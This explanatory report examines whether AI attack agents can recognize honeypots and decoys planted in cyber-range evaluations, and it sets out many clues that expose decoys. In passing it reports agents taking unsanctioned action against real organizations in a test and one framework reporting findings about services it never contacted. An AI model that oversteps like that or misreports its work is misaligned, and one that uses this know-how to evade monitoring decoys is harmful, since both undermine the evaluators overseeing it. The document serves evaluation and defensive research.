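# Whether AI agents can recognize decoys and honeypots in test networks

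## What are honeypots and decoys, and why are they put in test networks for AI?

In computer security, a decoy is a fake machine, service, file, account or credential (such as a password) that a defender plants to expose intruders who access it. Decoys on computers go back at least to the 1980s, when Cliff Stoll tracked German hackers through the systems of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California and helped catch one who had been selling secrets to the KGB. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, recounts that Stoll wrote bogus classified documents and fitted them with alarms that went off when someone opened one.

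Some network intruders are now AI agents, in which a language model chooses the commands and carries out an attack with little human help. Organizations that measure how well these agents break into networks have started to plant decoys in their tests and count how often an agent touches one. Interpreting that count requires knowing whether agents can tell a decoy from a real asset, and what they do when they can.

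### Honeypots and honeytokens

A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that visitors can connect to and that records what they do. A simple example is OpenCanary, a free program that poses as an ordinary network service and raises an alert when somebody tries to log in. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a set of lab experiments on AI agents and planted credentials, used OpenCanary as one of its alarms.

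Some definitions of a honeypot are broader. The *honeypot* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers a single file on a server, as long as it attracts intruders "like honey is attractive to bears". "Decoy" is the more convenient umbrella term. The *Decoy Object* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of defensive techniques includes files, user credentials, network resources and invented online personas.

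Honeypots differ in how much of a real system they reproduce, which specialists call the interaction level. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), describes these levels as a spectrum. A low-interaction honeypot is almost pure simulation. It may have only a few canned replies, so it is quick to set up and nearly harmless to the network around it, but also easy to unmask. A medium-interaction honeypot has some working functions behind restrictions. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system with a real operating system, so it convinces more visitors but costs more to run and carries a greater risk for its owner. The survey cites experts who doubt that a low-interaction honeypot will ever fool a skilled human attacker. The level also affects which clues a visitor can find, since a simulation may fail to do something that any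 genuine machine would do.

A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy piece of data that raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" in 2003 on a mailing list about honeypots, and Lance Spitzner used it the same year in an article from Symantec (2003). The standard example in the article is a hospital record for a fake patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor or nurse has any reason to open the record, so an employee who does is probably browsing through private files. In another example, the defender plants an email in an executive's mailbox with a login for a financial server, which is a honeypot. Anyone who tries the login has been reading the executive's mail. If the defender plants a different password in each mailbox, the login attempt also shows whose mail was read.

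### The premise of deception

All of these devices assume that legitimate users have no reason to touch a fake asset, so a touch is a strong sign of an intruder. Cox (2025) writes in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*: "We put this resource here, no-one should have read it."

Decoys raise fewer alerts than ordinary alarms, and those alerts are easier to interpret. When an alarm goes off on a real employee's account, someone has to find out whether the employee or a thief was using it. FDD (2021) describes that investigation as slow and sometimes inconclusive, whereas a decoy account has no authorized user to rule out. In *HoneyTokens*, a mailing-list message, Spitzner gave the example of an organization that receives 5,000 alerts a day, where a honeypot might raise five or ten. These figures were illustrative, not measured, but they convey why defenders find decoys attractive.

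Employees and AI agents doing legitimate work can also trigger decoys by mistake. The Symantec article allows for a confused employee who opens the wrong file, and recommends other tools to establish intent. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent with a legitimate job had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched a page containing a planted key, used that key instead and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

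### Test networks and the agents in them

A test network, or cyber range, is a network that evaluators build to measure attack or defense skills apart from real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models, uses several. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) contrasts them with capture-the-flag challenges, an older and simpler format. These challenges usually have a handful of servers at most, and the agent attacks a vulnerable one and scores by finding a hidden string of text. A cyber range has many machines behind internal barriers, often with different operating systems, so the agent has to explore, run into dead ends and use what it learned in one part of the network in another.

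One such range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ranges are supposed to be isolated, but evaluators sometimes allow outside access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI allowed internet access in a July 2026 test so that agents could download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

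The agent works in a loop. The language model receives a goal and a set of tools. It writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. This repeats, often for hundreds of steps, until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or budget.

Agents differ from the automated attack scripts that honeypots have caught for decades because they decide what to do next. A script with a fixed sequence may keep attacking a honeypot once it has started. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can take signs of deception into account and reconsider whether the machine is worth more effort.

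### An imagined run

Suppose evaluators build a small copy of a company's network, give an agent control of one employee's workstation, and tell it to copy the customer database. The agent lists the machines it can reach and finds a file server, a mail server and a database server. The database server requires a password the agent doesn't have, so the agent searches the shared folders on the file server. There it opens a page of an administrator's notes, which contains a user name and password for a machine that stores backups.

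The evaluators wrote those notes. No person or program in the network uses the account, and the monitoring software logs every use of the account's password. The agent reasons that a backup of the database would do as well as the original, so it logs in, and the software records the time and the address of the workstation.

MITRE's *Decoy User Credential* advises defenders to connect a planted login to a monitored decoy machine. If the evaluators follow this advice, the backup machine is a honeypot, and they can keep watching what the agent does inside it.

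Where the evaluators put the alarm also matters. In this run it is on the password, so the agent can read the notes without setting it off and has a chance to think before it acts. If the alarm were on the file, the agent would have set it off one step earlier, before it could judge the contents. Bowen and colleagues point out that an intruder may have to open a decoy document to find out whether it is real, and that opening it can be all the defender needs. In that case, an enticing file name may matter more than believable text.

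### Why evaluators plant decoys

A test network without monitoring measures whether an agent reaches its goal, even if its actions would have alerted defenders. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for actions that would trigger a security alert. Ghanem had written that the ability to avoid detection by a monitoring system was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks, and had found that existing capture-the-flag challenges rarely modeled good monitoring.

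Evaluators can install the kind of monitoring a real company uses in the range, and AISI has announced that it will test agents against active monitoring and real-time response. But the results are hard to interpret. Bridges and colleagues explain that single log entries often contain too little information, that the volume of data makes a careful attacker hard to spot, and that piecing together what happened takes expertise and slow manual work. For each run, an evaluator would have to judge whether a defender would have noticed the agent's traces among all the other data.

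A decoy removes most of that judgment. The log records whether anyone tried the planted password, and at what minute. Decoys can also take little work to set up, since a honeytoken can be a single invented file or database record. Evaluators thus get an unambiguous record of whether an intruder would have been noticed, at least by a defender who had planted a similar decoy in a similar place. It is harder to judge from that record how stealthy an agent is in general.

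Tracebit applied the method on a large scale in 2026. It had ten leading models attack a live cloud environment and recorded when they touched the decoys in it, over 951 attack runs by Tracebit's count. Tracebit sells canaries, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### Four events to keep apart

The log in the imagined run records only that the agent set off the decoy. It doesn't record three other events. The agent meets the decoy when a command brings the decoy into view. It recognizes the decoy when it concludes that the asset is fake. It avoids the decoy because of that recognition when it leaves the asset alone but would have used it if it had seemed real.

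Small changes to the imagined run produce different combinations:

| What the agent does | Meets the decoy | Recognizes it | Sets it off | Avoids it because it recognized it | Alert in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the notes and uses the password | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads the notes, calls the password a likely trap, uses it anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads the notes, calls the password a likely trap, looks for another way | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
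| Reads the notes, but has already found a working database password elsewhere | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Never opens the shared folder | No | No | No | No | No |

Three of these runs end with an empty log, but the agent recognized the decoy in only one of them, so an untouched decoy does not prove that the agent recognized it. An alert also does not prove that the agent was fooled.

Bowen and colleagues made similar distinctions when they listed the properties of a good decoy. A conspicuous decoy is easy to find, which they measure by the number of actions needed to bring it into view. A file on the desktop needs none. An enticing decoy is as likely to be picked by an intruder as the documents they are after. A detectable decoy reliably raises an alert when someone accesses it.

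Believability they define by an experiment. An adversary receives two documents, one authentic and one a decoy, and tries to pick out the authentic one. The decoy is perfect if the adversary succeeds with probability 1/2, which is what guessing would achieve. Only this experiment measures recognition. The chance of an alert in a given run depends on the other properties too:

P(alert) = P(meets the decoy) × P(touches it, given that it meets it) × P(the alarm works, given a touch)

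Recognition affects only the middle factor, whether an agent uses a decoy it has met, and an agent may also pass up an asset for other reasons. Suppose two hypothetical agents are tested with an alarm that always works. The first meets the decoy in half of its runs, never suspects anything, and uses the password in 80 percent of those runs. The second meets the decoy in every run, recognizes and avoids it in 60 percent of them, and uses the password in the rest. Both agents set off the decoy in 40 percent of their runs.

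In Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent left decoys untouched without any sign that it recognized them. The target was a mock web service that held synthetic records. It had a genuine flaw, a developer page that exposed a working key, and Ghifiardi placed decoys beside it, including a backup file with a planted key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the working key and exported the records within six web requests, without requesting a decoy. Two sessions with one small model cannot establish a rate, but they show that an agent with a working route can miss every trap in the network.

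Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a planted key in its place, where the agent would come across it. The agent used the key in 19 of 20 sessions. However, the model had also changed, and the new instructions told the agent which pages to look at, so the two experiments do not isolate the effect of placement. In a further run, a legitimate agent saw the planted key and did not use it. This does not show that the agent recognized the decoy, because it may have had no use for another key.

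An evaluator needs evidence from outside the alarm log to count such a case as avoidance. The agent may have written in its reasoning that it suspected a decoy, or a comparison run may show that the same agent takes the same key when it is genuine.

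## What can give a decoy away?

A feature of a machine or file is evidence of a decoy if it is more common among decoys than among genuine assets. Most such features also turn up on real systems that somebody set up in a hurry, so an agent that relies on them will sometimes mistake a genuine asset for a decoy.

Researchers have collected such clues for more than twenty years, mostly for honeypots. Bridges and colleagues sorted this work into four "detection vectors":

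- Contents and network posture: what the machine claims to be does not fit what a visitor finds on it, for example when a supposed smart device runs several databases.
- Outputs and behavior: replies are wrong, frozen or oddly timed.
- Functional limits: the machine reports that it did something, such as downloading a file, but nothing happened.
- Feature synthesis: a program weighs many of these clues together, usually with machine learning. This is a way of using evidence and not a further kind of evidence.

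A planted file or password has contents and a location but hardly any behavior, so mainly the first vector applies to it. Research on detecting honeytokens started later. *Towards Systematic Honeytoken Fingerprinting*, from 2020, was the first paper on the subject as far as its authors knew.

### Names, contents and signs of use

A decoy has to attract intruders, so its owner often names it after something they want. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) advises that a decoy file cover the same topics as the real documents it protects, so that intruders searching for those topics find it. An owner who overdoes this chooses a file name that suggests secret contents more openly than a name most employees would choose. A machine's name can also be implausible because it breaks the naming pattern of all the neighboring machines.

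Real employees choose bad names too, and two companies that merge may keep two naming patterns for years. Atlassian, a software company, jokes in a blog post that an attacker would not be suspicious of cloud keys in a text file on the security chief's desktop, even if the file name identified them as the keys to the most powerful account, because real keys turn up in such places "naturally".

Decoy files often contain little because believable content takes time and effort to write. Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* that having to write it by hand limits the use of decoy files. The text, tables and charts have to agree with each other and with the real documents nearby. Owners who skip this work leave empty folders, generic text without names or dates, or a set of files that all date from the same afternoon. Real shared folders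 can show similar signs, though, because they also hold templates and abandoned drafts, and moving files to a new server can reset all their dates.

A password is so short that it gives little evidence of whether it is fake. Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, had GPT-3.5 invent fake passwords to store beside real ones, and measured how often a statistical attack could tell the two apart. The attack succeeded 15.15 percent of the time, compared with 29.29 percent reported for an older generation method. The text around a planted password and its location are therefore probably more revealing than the password itself.

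Machines that people have used for years accumulate logs, leftover files and traces of removed programs. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) called these traces "wear and tear" and showed how malware could use their absence to recognize a sandbox, an isolated machine where security companies run suspicious programs. An intruder could recognize a newly installed honeypot in the same way. Reti and colleagues include log files among their honeytokens partly because a record of ordinary daily activity can persuade an intruder that the machine is in real use.

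A newly installed server shows no signs of use either, and some companies rebuild their servers from a template many times a day. A lack of use is an even weaker clue in a test network, where the evaluators installed everything recently and nobody works. The genuine targets may look as unused as the decoys.

### Replies and logins

A visitor who makes different requests to a low-interaction honeypot may get the same canned reply each time. Bridges and colleagues mention a list of running programs that should update continuously but never changes. Some real systems are just as repetitive. A cheap network device may have a single status page, and a web server may return a stored copy of a page.

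A decoy's replies contradict one another when the owner has simulated the parts of a system separately. *Secure (S)Hell* (2021) describes a program that sits between a visitor and a real machine and adds fake files to what the visitor sees. Other programs on the machine cannot see these files, so a file may appear in a listing but be missing when a program tries to open it. The paper concedes that detection is unavoidable unless the owner copies the fake file to the machine or disguises the error.

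A similar problem arises when a simple honeypot passes an interesting visitor to a more complete one. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the two may report different software versions or offer different kinds of encryption. But a large, real website can also give contradictory replies, because it spreads visitors over many servers and an administrator may have updated only some of them.

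The first documented method of detecting honeypots by their functional limits dates from 2004, when, as Bridges and colleagues recount, Neal Krawetz described a tool that email spammers used to check the relay machines they hid behind. The tool asked a relay to connect back to the spammer's own computer. If the relay reported success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot. A company firewall may also block a genuine machine's outgoing connections, but then the machine would normally report a failure.

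Logins can give a decoy away because an owner who wants to watch intruders has to let them in. Vetterl, Clayton and Walden (2019), in *Counting Outdated Honeypots*, tried the 500 most common passwords on copies of Cowrie, a popular honeypot that imitates a remote login to a Linux machine. In four rounds between March 2017 and January 2018, they got into 66 to 78 percent of the copies. About 10 percent rejected every password, probably because their owners only wanted to collect the guesses.

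An easy login is therefore common among honeypots of this kind, but an agent that relies on this sign will miss many of them. The researchers tried passwords only on machines they had already identified as honeypots, so their figures do not show how many genuine servers would have let them in. Many routers and cameras still use their factory password. A login that accepts any password is much stronger evidence of a honeypot.

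### Known software: the history of fingerprinting

Many honeypots are copies of the same few free programs. If one copy has a fingerprint, meaning a feature that a genuine system would not show, others probably have it too, and a visitor can check for it routinely. Honeypot developers knew about this early. Niels Provos, who released a program called Honeyd in 2004, designed its simulated machines to pass the scanning tools of the day, but other researchers soon found new inconsistencies.

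Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, found a weakness that many honeypots shared. The honeypots' developers had used ready-made libraries to handle network protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. These libraries follow the published standards, but the standards leave many details open, and the libraries implement those details differently from the servers that the honeypots imitate. In one case, the real server's developers had changed an arbitrary detail of its opening message years earlier, and the honeypot developers had not noticed.

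Vetterl and Clayton searched for these differences automatically. For SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines, they set up 14 versions of genuine and imitation servers in a laboratory. They sent each one more than 11 million variants of the opening messages, most of them unusual or malformed, and turned every reply into a list of numbers. They then compared the replies in pairs by their cosine similarity:

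similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is 1 if two replies have identical features and 0 if they have none in common. For each variant, the researchers added up the scores for all pairs, then kept the variant with the lowest sum because it separated the servers best. They repeated this for Telnet, an older login protocol, and HTTP, the web protocol. No honeypot matched a genuine server on every variant.

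They then scanned 78 percent of all IPv4 addresses and sent the best message for each protocol to the machines that responded. They found 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds, on 6,125 addresses. For SSH, the error rate was 1.83 percent at the setting where false alarms and misses were equally frequent. No public list of honeypots exists, so they treated their own exact matches as the truth. The error rate therefore measures how closely a quick test agrees with a careful one, and it doesn't count honeypots that both tests missed.

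Owners had often neglected these honeypots. Of the 2,779 SSH honeypots, 27 percent had not been updated for at least 31 months. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of AI agents and honeypots, applies this figure to all 7,605 honeypots, but Vetterl and Clayton determined the age of only the SSH ones. About a fifth of the SSH honeypots also shared a cryptographic key that should be unique to each machine, presumably because their owners had copied one installation many times. Owners of genuine servers do this too, and Vetterl and Clayton cite earlier research that found hundreds of thousands of duplicate keys.

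*Detect Me If You... Oh Wait* (Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues, 2019) found even more honeypots with a cruder method, which looked only for those still on their default settings. The study used 20 signatures, 17 of its own and 3 from an existing scanning tool, to recognize 14 free honeypot programs by signs such as an unusual greeting, an odd error message or a date that never changed. It found 19,208 honeypots in 637 separately run networks. One cluster belonged to a well-known security center, which used it to monitor attacks.

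Morishita and colleagues first tried the signatures on servers they took to be genuine and got no false alarms. But most of these servers ran the 10,000 most visited websites, official download sites or university mail systems, which professionals maintain. The test included only six small devices (four routers and two storage units), so it provides little evidence about old or badly configured equipment, where false alarms are most likely.

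Even a machine's name can give a decoy away. Vetterl and colleagues found that the most common machine name among the Cowrie honeypots they entered came from the installation script of a popular honeypot bundle. A web search for the name returned only the bundle's source files. If a language model was trained on public code, its training data may well include those files.

Signatures go out of date when developers fix what gave their program away. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, tested a published signature for Conpot, a honeypot that imitates industrial equipment. Of 70 machines they had identified as Conpot by other means, only 2 still matched the signature. An agent that knows an old signature could mistake a honeypot for a real machine because the signature is missing.

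### Position in the network

Mladenov and colleagues studied industrial control systems, the computers that run factory lines, power grids and fuel tanks. Engineers should not expose these to the public internet, yet in April 2024 around 140,000 machines there responded as if they were industrial devices. The researchers tried to determine how many were honeypots, relying largely on each machine's surroundings.

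An industrial controller belongs near the equipment it controls, so researchers treated any apparent industrial device in a commercial data center as a probable honeypot. They also treated machines with more than 30 open ports (numbered entry points to a machine's services) as probable honeypots, because a real controller has a narrow job and about 89 percent of all the machines had ten or fewer. Where known honeypot signatures existed, they used those too.

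This method classified 15 percent of the machines as honeypots in April 2024 and about 25 percent in January 2025. Cordeiro and colleagues summarize this as roughly one in five being "honeypots or otherwise anomalous systems". The looser wording is sensible because a third of the suspects in the April count were low-confidence cases, and excluding them lowers the share to just under 10 percent.

Location and the number of open ports identify standard honeypots very well. These two clues alone would have exposed 99.8 percent of 1,612 imitation fuel-tank gauges that also had a known signature. The false-alarm rate, the share of genuine machines wrongly labeled as honeypots, is much less certain because the researchers could confirm only a handful of cases with the owners. They also found that three-quarters of the suspected honeypots were at hosting companies, but this follows partly from their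 rule that any industrial device at a hosting company is a suspect.

Sometimes a device's location is the only clue left. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) describes controllers at a Japanese research institution that responded exactly like production equipment, possibly because they were real production equipment not connected to a factory. The paper considered them likely honeypots because a research institution owned them. To confirm this from the devices themselves, a visitor would have to check whether the sensor readings change in response to commands, as they would in a real plant.

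Inside a company's network, isolation can give a decoy away. Nobody uses a decoy, so other machines have no reason to contact it, and no real document or configuration file mentions it unless the defender planted the reference. But a standby server that waits for the main one to fail can look just as isolated.

### What a model can read and what needs measuring

Some clues are already in the text that an agent's tools return, and others appear only if the agent runs a further test or makes a comparison.

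| Clue | What ordinary output contains | What takes a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting or implausible name | The name and its folder | Comparing it with other names in the network |
| Thin or undated contents | The text and the file's dates | Checking whether the people and accounts in it appear elsewhere |
| Known signature | Default names and greetings | Examining the raw bytes of a protocol |
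| Fixed or contradictory replies | Each single reply | Repeating requests and comparing the results |
| Login that accepts anything | The fact that a login worked | Finding out whether a wrong password would have worked too |
| Missing signs of use | Logs and leftover files | Watching whether new traces appear |
| Position in the network | The address and the list of services | Observing traffic over time |

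A honeypot may respond more slowly than the device it imitates because simulation and logging take time. Bridges and colleagues cite research in which delays on Honeyd's simulated network links could differ from real ones by a factor of ten, and *Time-to-Lie* (2024) uses the timing of a basic network message to identify industrial honeypots. A language model can use this clue only if a tool prints the delay, and the delay means little without measurements from real devices at a similar distance.

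The evidence that can give a decoy away also depends on whether the agent has logged in. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* uses protocol details before login, and afterwards checks whether the agent's commands have real and lasting effects.

The clues a model can read are also the easiest for a defender to fake with another model. According to Bridges and colleagues, a language model inside a honeypot can write varied files and plausible replies, but it cannot hide the machine's open ports, reproduce real timing or generate actual network traffic.

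A clue that an agent can read may still be weak evidence of a decoy. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture* describes traces of virtualization as the most common giveaway. Defenders often run honeypots as virtual machines, with several on one physical computer, and the virtualization software leaves traces that a visitor can find. But companies now run many of their real servers this way, and evaluators build test networks from virtual machines too, so the traces hardly help an agent tell decoys from targets in those networks. An agent may also see a good clue without recognizing what it means. Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents with and without instructions about honeypots received nearly the same signals, but generally only the instructed ones took them as signs of deception.

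### Two hard cases

A neglected real server can match most of the clues above. If a contractor installed it eight years ago and nobody has maintained it since, it might still have its default name and a common password. Its software might be long out of date, its services might be unrelated to each other, and no one might have saved a file on it for months.

Some real machines look like honeypots. Mladenov and colleagues found 388 industrial devices that shared an internet address with a mail server, which looks like a honeypot imitating too many things at once. When they examined some of these, they found the mail and web servers of actual industrial plants. A router was probably passing traffic for several machines through one address. They also found that about 1 percent of the devices they had classified as real matched a honeypot signature. Most of those belonged to customers of two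 Turkish internet providers, so an unusual configuration may have been responsible.

False alarms of this kind matter more when decoys are rare. Suppose that 5 of the 100 machines in a network are decoys, and that 80 percent of decoys but only 10 percent of genuine machines show a certain clue. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is general:

P(decoy | clue) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

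So 70 percent of the machines with this clue are genuine, even though the clue is eight times as common among decoys. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability that a machine is a decoy from 30 to 77 percent. But the clues on a neglected server are not independent, because neglect explains the default name, the weak password and the old software. An agent that treats them as independent evidence will be too confident that it has found a decoy.

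Signs that neglect does not explain would be better evidence. A carelessly built honeypot lacks the old logs and remains of past work found on an abandoned server, and it does not really carry out the commands it receives, as the server does.

The other hard case is a file called passwords.txt, because the name alone is weak evidence either way. *Secure (S)Hell* proposes a fake file with exactly this name, but people also keep real ones. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily notes on security incidents, points out that even experienced developers leave working credentials in files by mistake, and that companies exist to scan for such credentials.

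The contents of a password list may help show whether it is a decoy. A real list has usually grown over the years, with private logins next to work ones, a few crossed-out entries and accounts that other documents in the network also mention. A fake one may contain only a single, very valuable login. These signs can mislead, because a careful defender can imitate a messy list and a tidy administrator can produce a short one. An agent can be certain that a password is genuine only by trying it, and trying a decoy password sets off the alarm.

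## Do AI agents recognize honeypots without being told to look for them?

In an experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues, AI agents given no instructions about honeypots recognized 19 percent of those they faced. They recognized two-thirds of the honeypots that imitated an SSH login, but none of the 216 that used one common industrial protocol. When the researchers supplied known fingerprints and a rule for interpreting them, agents using the same models recognized 97 percent.

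Earlier work left the question open. Bridges and colleagues describe a system that uses a language model to examine honeypots for realism, and conclude that attackers with language models can fingerprint honeypots automatically. But that model's task was to find flaws, whereas an agent in a test network is trying to break in. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky used decoys and traps to disrupt attacking agents, but those agents had no special means of recognizing deception. Cordeiro and colleagues asked what changes when an agent has such means.

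### One agent, two sets of instructions

Cordeiro and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built an agent called Rouxii. In each run, it examined one target machine running a few services. The agent's software scanned the machine for open ports, and the language model chose tests from a fixed list. Ordinary programs carried out the tests and returned the results. The model then labeled each service "honeypot", "real" or "absent". Because the test programs always work the same way, the evidence did not depend on the model's skill at writing commands.

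The uninstructed agents received the raw test results. The instructed agents also received labels for any known fingerprints in the results, an explanation of each label, and a rule for which labels mean "honeypot". The two groups were otherwise identical, with the same models, list of tests, targets and order of work.

Even the agents that weren't told to look for honeypots had to consider the possibility, because "honeypot" was one of the three answers they could give. An agent that isn't asked for a verdict might do worse than their 19 percent recognition rate.

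The researchers used three honeypot programs:

- Cowrie, which imitates an SSH server.
- Conpot, which imitates an industrial controller with three services: the industrial protocols Modbus and S7, and a web page.
- GasPot, which imitates the gauge that monitors fuel tanks at a filling station.

The SSH service could be Cowrie, a genuine server or absent, and Conpot and GasPot could each be present or absent. This gave 12 possible combinations. The researchers dropped the one in which all three were absent, leaving 11 network setups.

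The study used three open models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 27 billion, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion. Each model went through every setup twelve times in both groups. Including runs of two other frameworks, the study collected 1,544 reports.

### Recognition by service

The table shows how many honeypot services the agents correctly labeled, for all three models together.

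| Service | Honeypots | Uninstructed Rouxii | Instructed Rouxii |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH (Cowrie) | 144 | 98 (68%) | 141 (98%) |
| Web page (Conpot) | 216 | 82 (38%) | 215 (99.5%) |
| S7 (Conpot) | 216 | 4 (2%) | 215 (99.5%) |
| Modbus (Conpot) | 216 | 0 (0%) | 194 (90%) |
| Tank gauge (GasPot) | 216 | 5 (2%) | 214 (99%) |
| All | 1,008 | 189 (19%) | 979 (97%) |

The uninstructed agents recognized 189 honeypots, 180 of them on SSH or web pages. They recognized 9 of 648, or 1.4 percent, on the three industrial protocols. Cordeiro and colleagues report 11 percent for industrial services because they include Conpot's web page.

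The models also differed in which honeypots they recognized. Without instructions to look for honeypots, Gemma recognized all 48 of its SSH honeypots but none of its 72 web pages. The DeepSeek model recognized 30 SSH honeypots and 58 web pages, and Qwen recognized 20 SSH honeypots and 24 web pages.

The overall rate also depends on what counts as a honeypot. Conpot is a single program with three services, so each copy counts three times toward the total of 1,008. If recognizing at least one of those services counts as recognizing the copy, the uninstructed agents recognized about a third of the 576 copies of the three programs.

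The DeepSeek model labeled most of Conpot's web pages as honeypots, but never the Modbus or S7 service of the same program. It did not infer from a fake web page that the controller behind it might also be fake, as an attacker might well do. This may be partly due to Rouxii's design, which gave the model the test results one at a time. Distrusting the whole machine would have led to errors in this experiment, though, because three of the four setups with a genuine SSH server also ran fake industrial services on the same machine.

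In each of the twelve cycles, the uninstructed agents recognized at most 23.8 percent of the honeypots and the instructed agents recognized at least 94 percent, so chance does not explain the gap between the two groups. But every cycle used the same three honeypot programs, so this consistency is weak evidence of how agents would do with other honeypots.

### How the uninstructed models reasoned

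Cordeiro and colleagues quote some of the agents' reasoning, including that of the two other frameworks. The models usually noticed something a real service would not do and inferred a simulation. In one run, Gemma saw that an SSH server had accepted several generic or invented accounts and called this "characteristic of a honeypot". In another, Qwen was already logged in when a standard search command rejected one of its usual options. Qwen concluded that somebody had replaced or restricted the command, and listed both stripped-down containers and honeypots as possible explanations.

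Agents reached some of the other correct verdicts for weak reasons. One agent using Qwen judged an industrial port to be a decoy because it accepted a connection and then stayed silent. A real controller might have done the same, since it also responds only to messages in its own protocol. An agent using Gemma noticed that a tank gauge sent the same reply to every request. This can indicate a simulation, but a real device can also send the same error message to every request it doesn't understand.

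In a third case, Qwen found two dates on a web page suspicious. One was decades old, which was a good clue. The other was in July 2026, which Qwen took to be in the future, but it was probably the date of the run. Models often misjudge how much time has passed since the end of their training data.

Uninstructed models mostly recognized honeypots that contradicted themselves or common sense. For example, an attacker needs no special knowledge of honeypots to see that a server should not let in an account that does not exist. Conpot's industrial services were instead identifiable by default names, which look ordinary to anyone who does not know where they come from. The models may have encountered these names in training, since Conpot's source code is public, but they hardly ever used them to identify the honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues offer another explanation, that models have seen much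 more text about SSH and the web than about industrial protocols. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the familiar protocols also had the most obvious contradictions.

### The same models in other frameworks

Cordeiro and colleagues ran the same three models in two existing attack frameworks, neither of which has a mechanism for recognizing honeypots. PentestGPT, which plans a whole attack and lets the model choose the tools, recognized 106 of 1,008 honeypots (11 percent). HackingBuddy starts with a working SSH login and tries to gain administrator rights, so it faced only SSH honeypots. It recognized 31 of 198 (16 percent).

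These rates look similar to the 19 percent for uninstructed Rouxii, but the results on genuine SSH servers show an important difference. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the share of SSH honeypots that the agent recognized, and the second is the share of genuine SSH servers that it wrongly called honeypots.

| Model | Uninstructed Rouxii | PentestGPT | HackingBuddy |
|---|---|---|---|
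| Gemma 4 31B | 48/48, 0/48 | 3/48, 7/48 | 1/66, 2/66 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 20/48, 5/48 | 1/48, 2/48 | 6/66, 7/66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30/48, 2/48 | 4/48, 10/48 | 24/66, 26/66 |
| All | 98/144, 7/144 | 8/144, 19/144 | 31/198, 35/198 |

HackingBuddy labeled genuine servers as honeypots slightly more often than it did actual honeypots, so its labels were no use for telling the two apart. PentestGPT did even worse on SSH. But Rouxii, when not told to look for honeypots, used the label 14 times as often for honeypots as for genuine servers.

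Recognition most likely depended on the evidence each framework collected. One of Rouxii's fixed tests tries to log in with an invented account, and the result appears in plain text. HackingBuddy started with a working login, so it had no reason to try an invented one. PentestGPT could have tried one, but only if the model proposed it. Gemma recognized every SSH honeypot when the framework included this test, and almost none when it didn't.

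The researchers had chosen the tests, so Rouxii's uninstructed agents benefited from the researchers' knowledge of honeypots. The comparison is imperfect because the frameworks also differ in other ways. Cordeiro and colleagues note that PentestGPT and HackingBuddy gave the model a long report to judge all at once, which may have lowered their scores.

### Stalls and misjudgments

PentestGPT also scored low because it reached a verdict on only 382 of the 1,008 honeypots. It stalled on 511, meaning its tools never got a usable response and the run ended without a verdict. For the remaining 115, it reported findings about a service it had never contacted, which Cordeiro and colleagues classify as hallucinations.

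The study counts every outcome except the verdict "honeypot" as a failure. This is reasonable for a recognition rate over all the honeypots in the network, because an agent that never reaches a verdict has not recognized the honeypot. An agent that stalls can also help the defender by wasting the attacker's time. With the DeepSeek model, PentestGPT took almost two and a half hours per run on average, while uninstructed Rouxii averaged about five minutes across the three models.

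But a stalled agent has not mistaken a honeypot for a real machine. PentestGPT mostly used general-purpose connection tools that do not support industrial protocols, so the honeypot accepted the connection and then waited for a valid message that never came. Cordeiro and colleagues interpret these stalls as a success for the honeypots, but they did not test whether PentestGPT would also stall on real industrial equipment. PentestGPT gave no usable verdict on real SSH servers in 43 of 144 cases.

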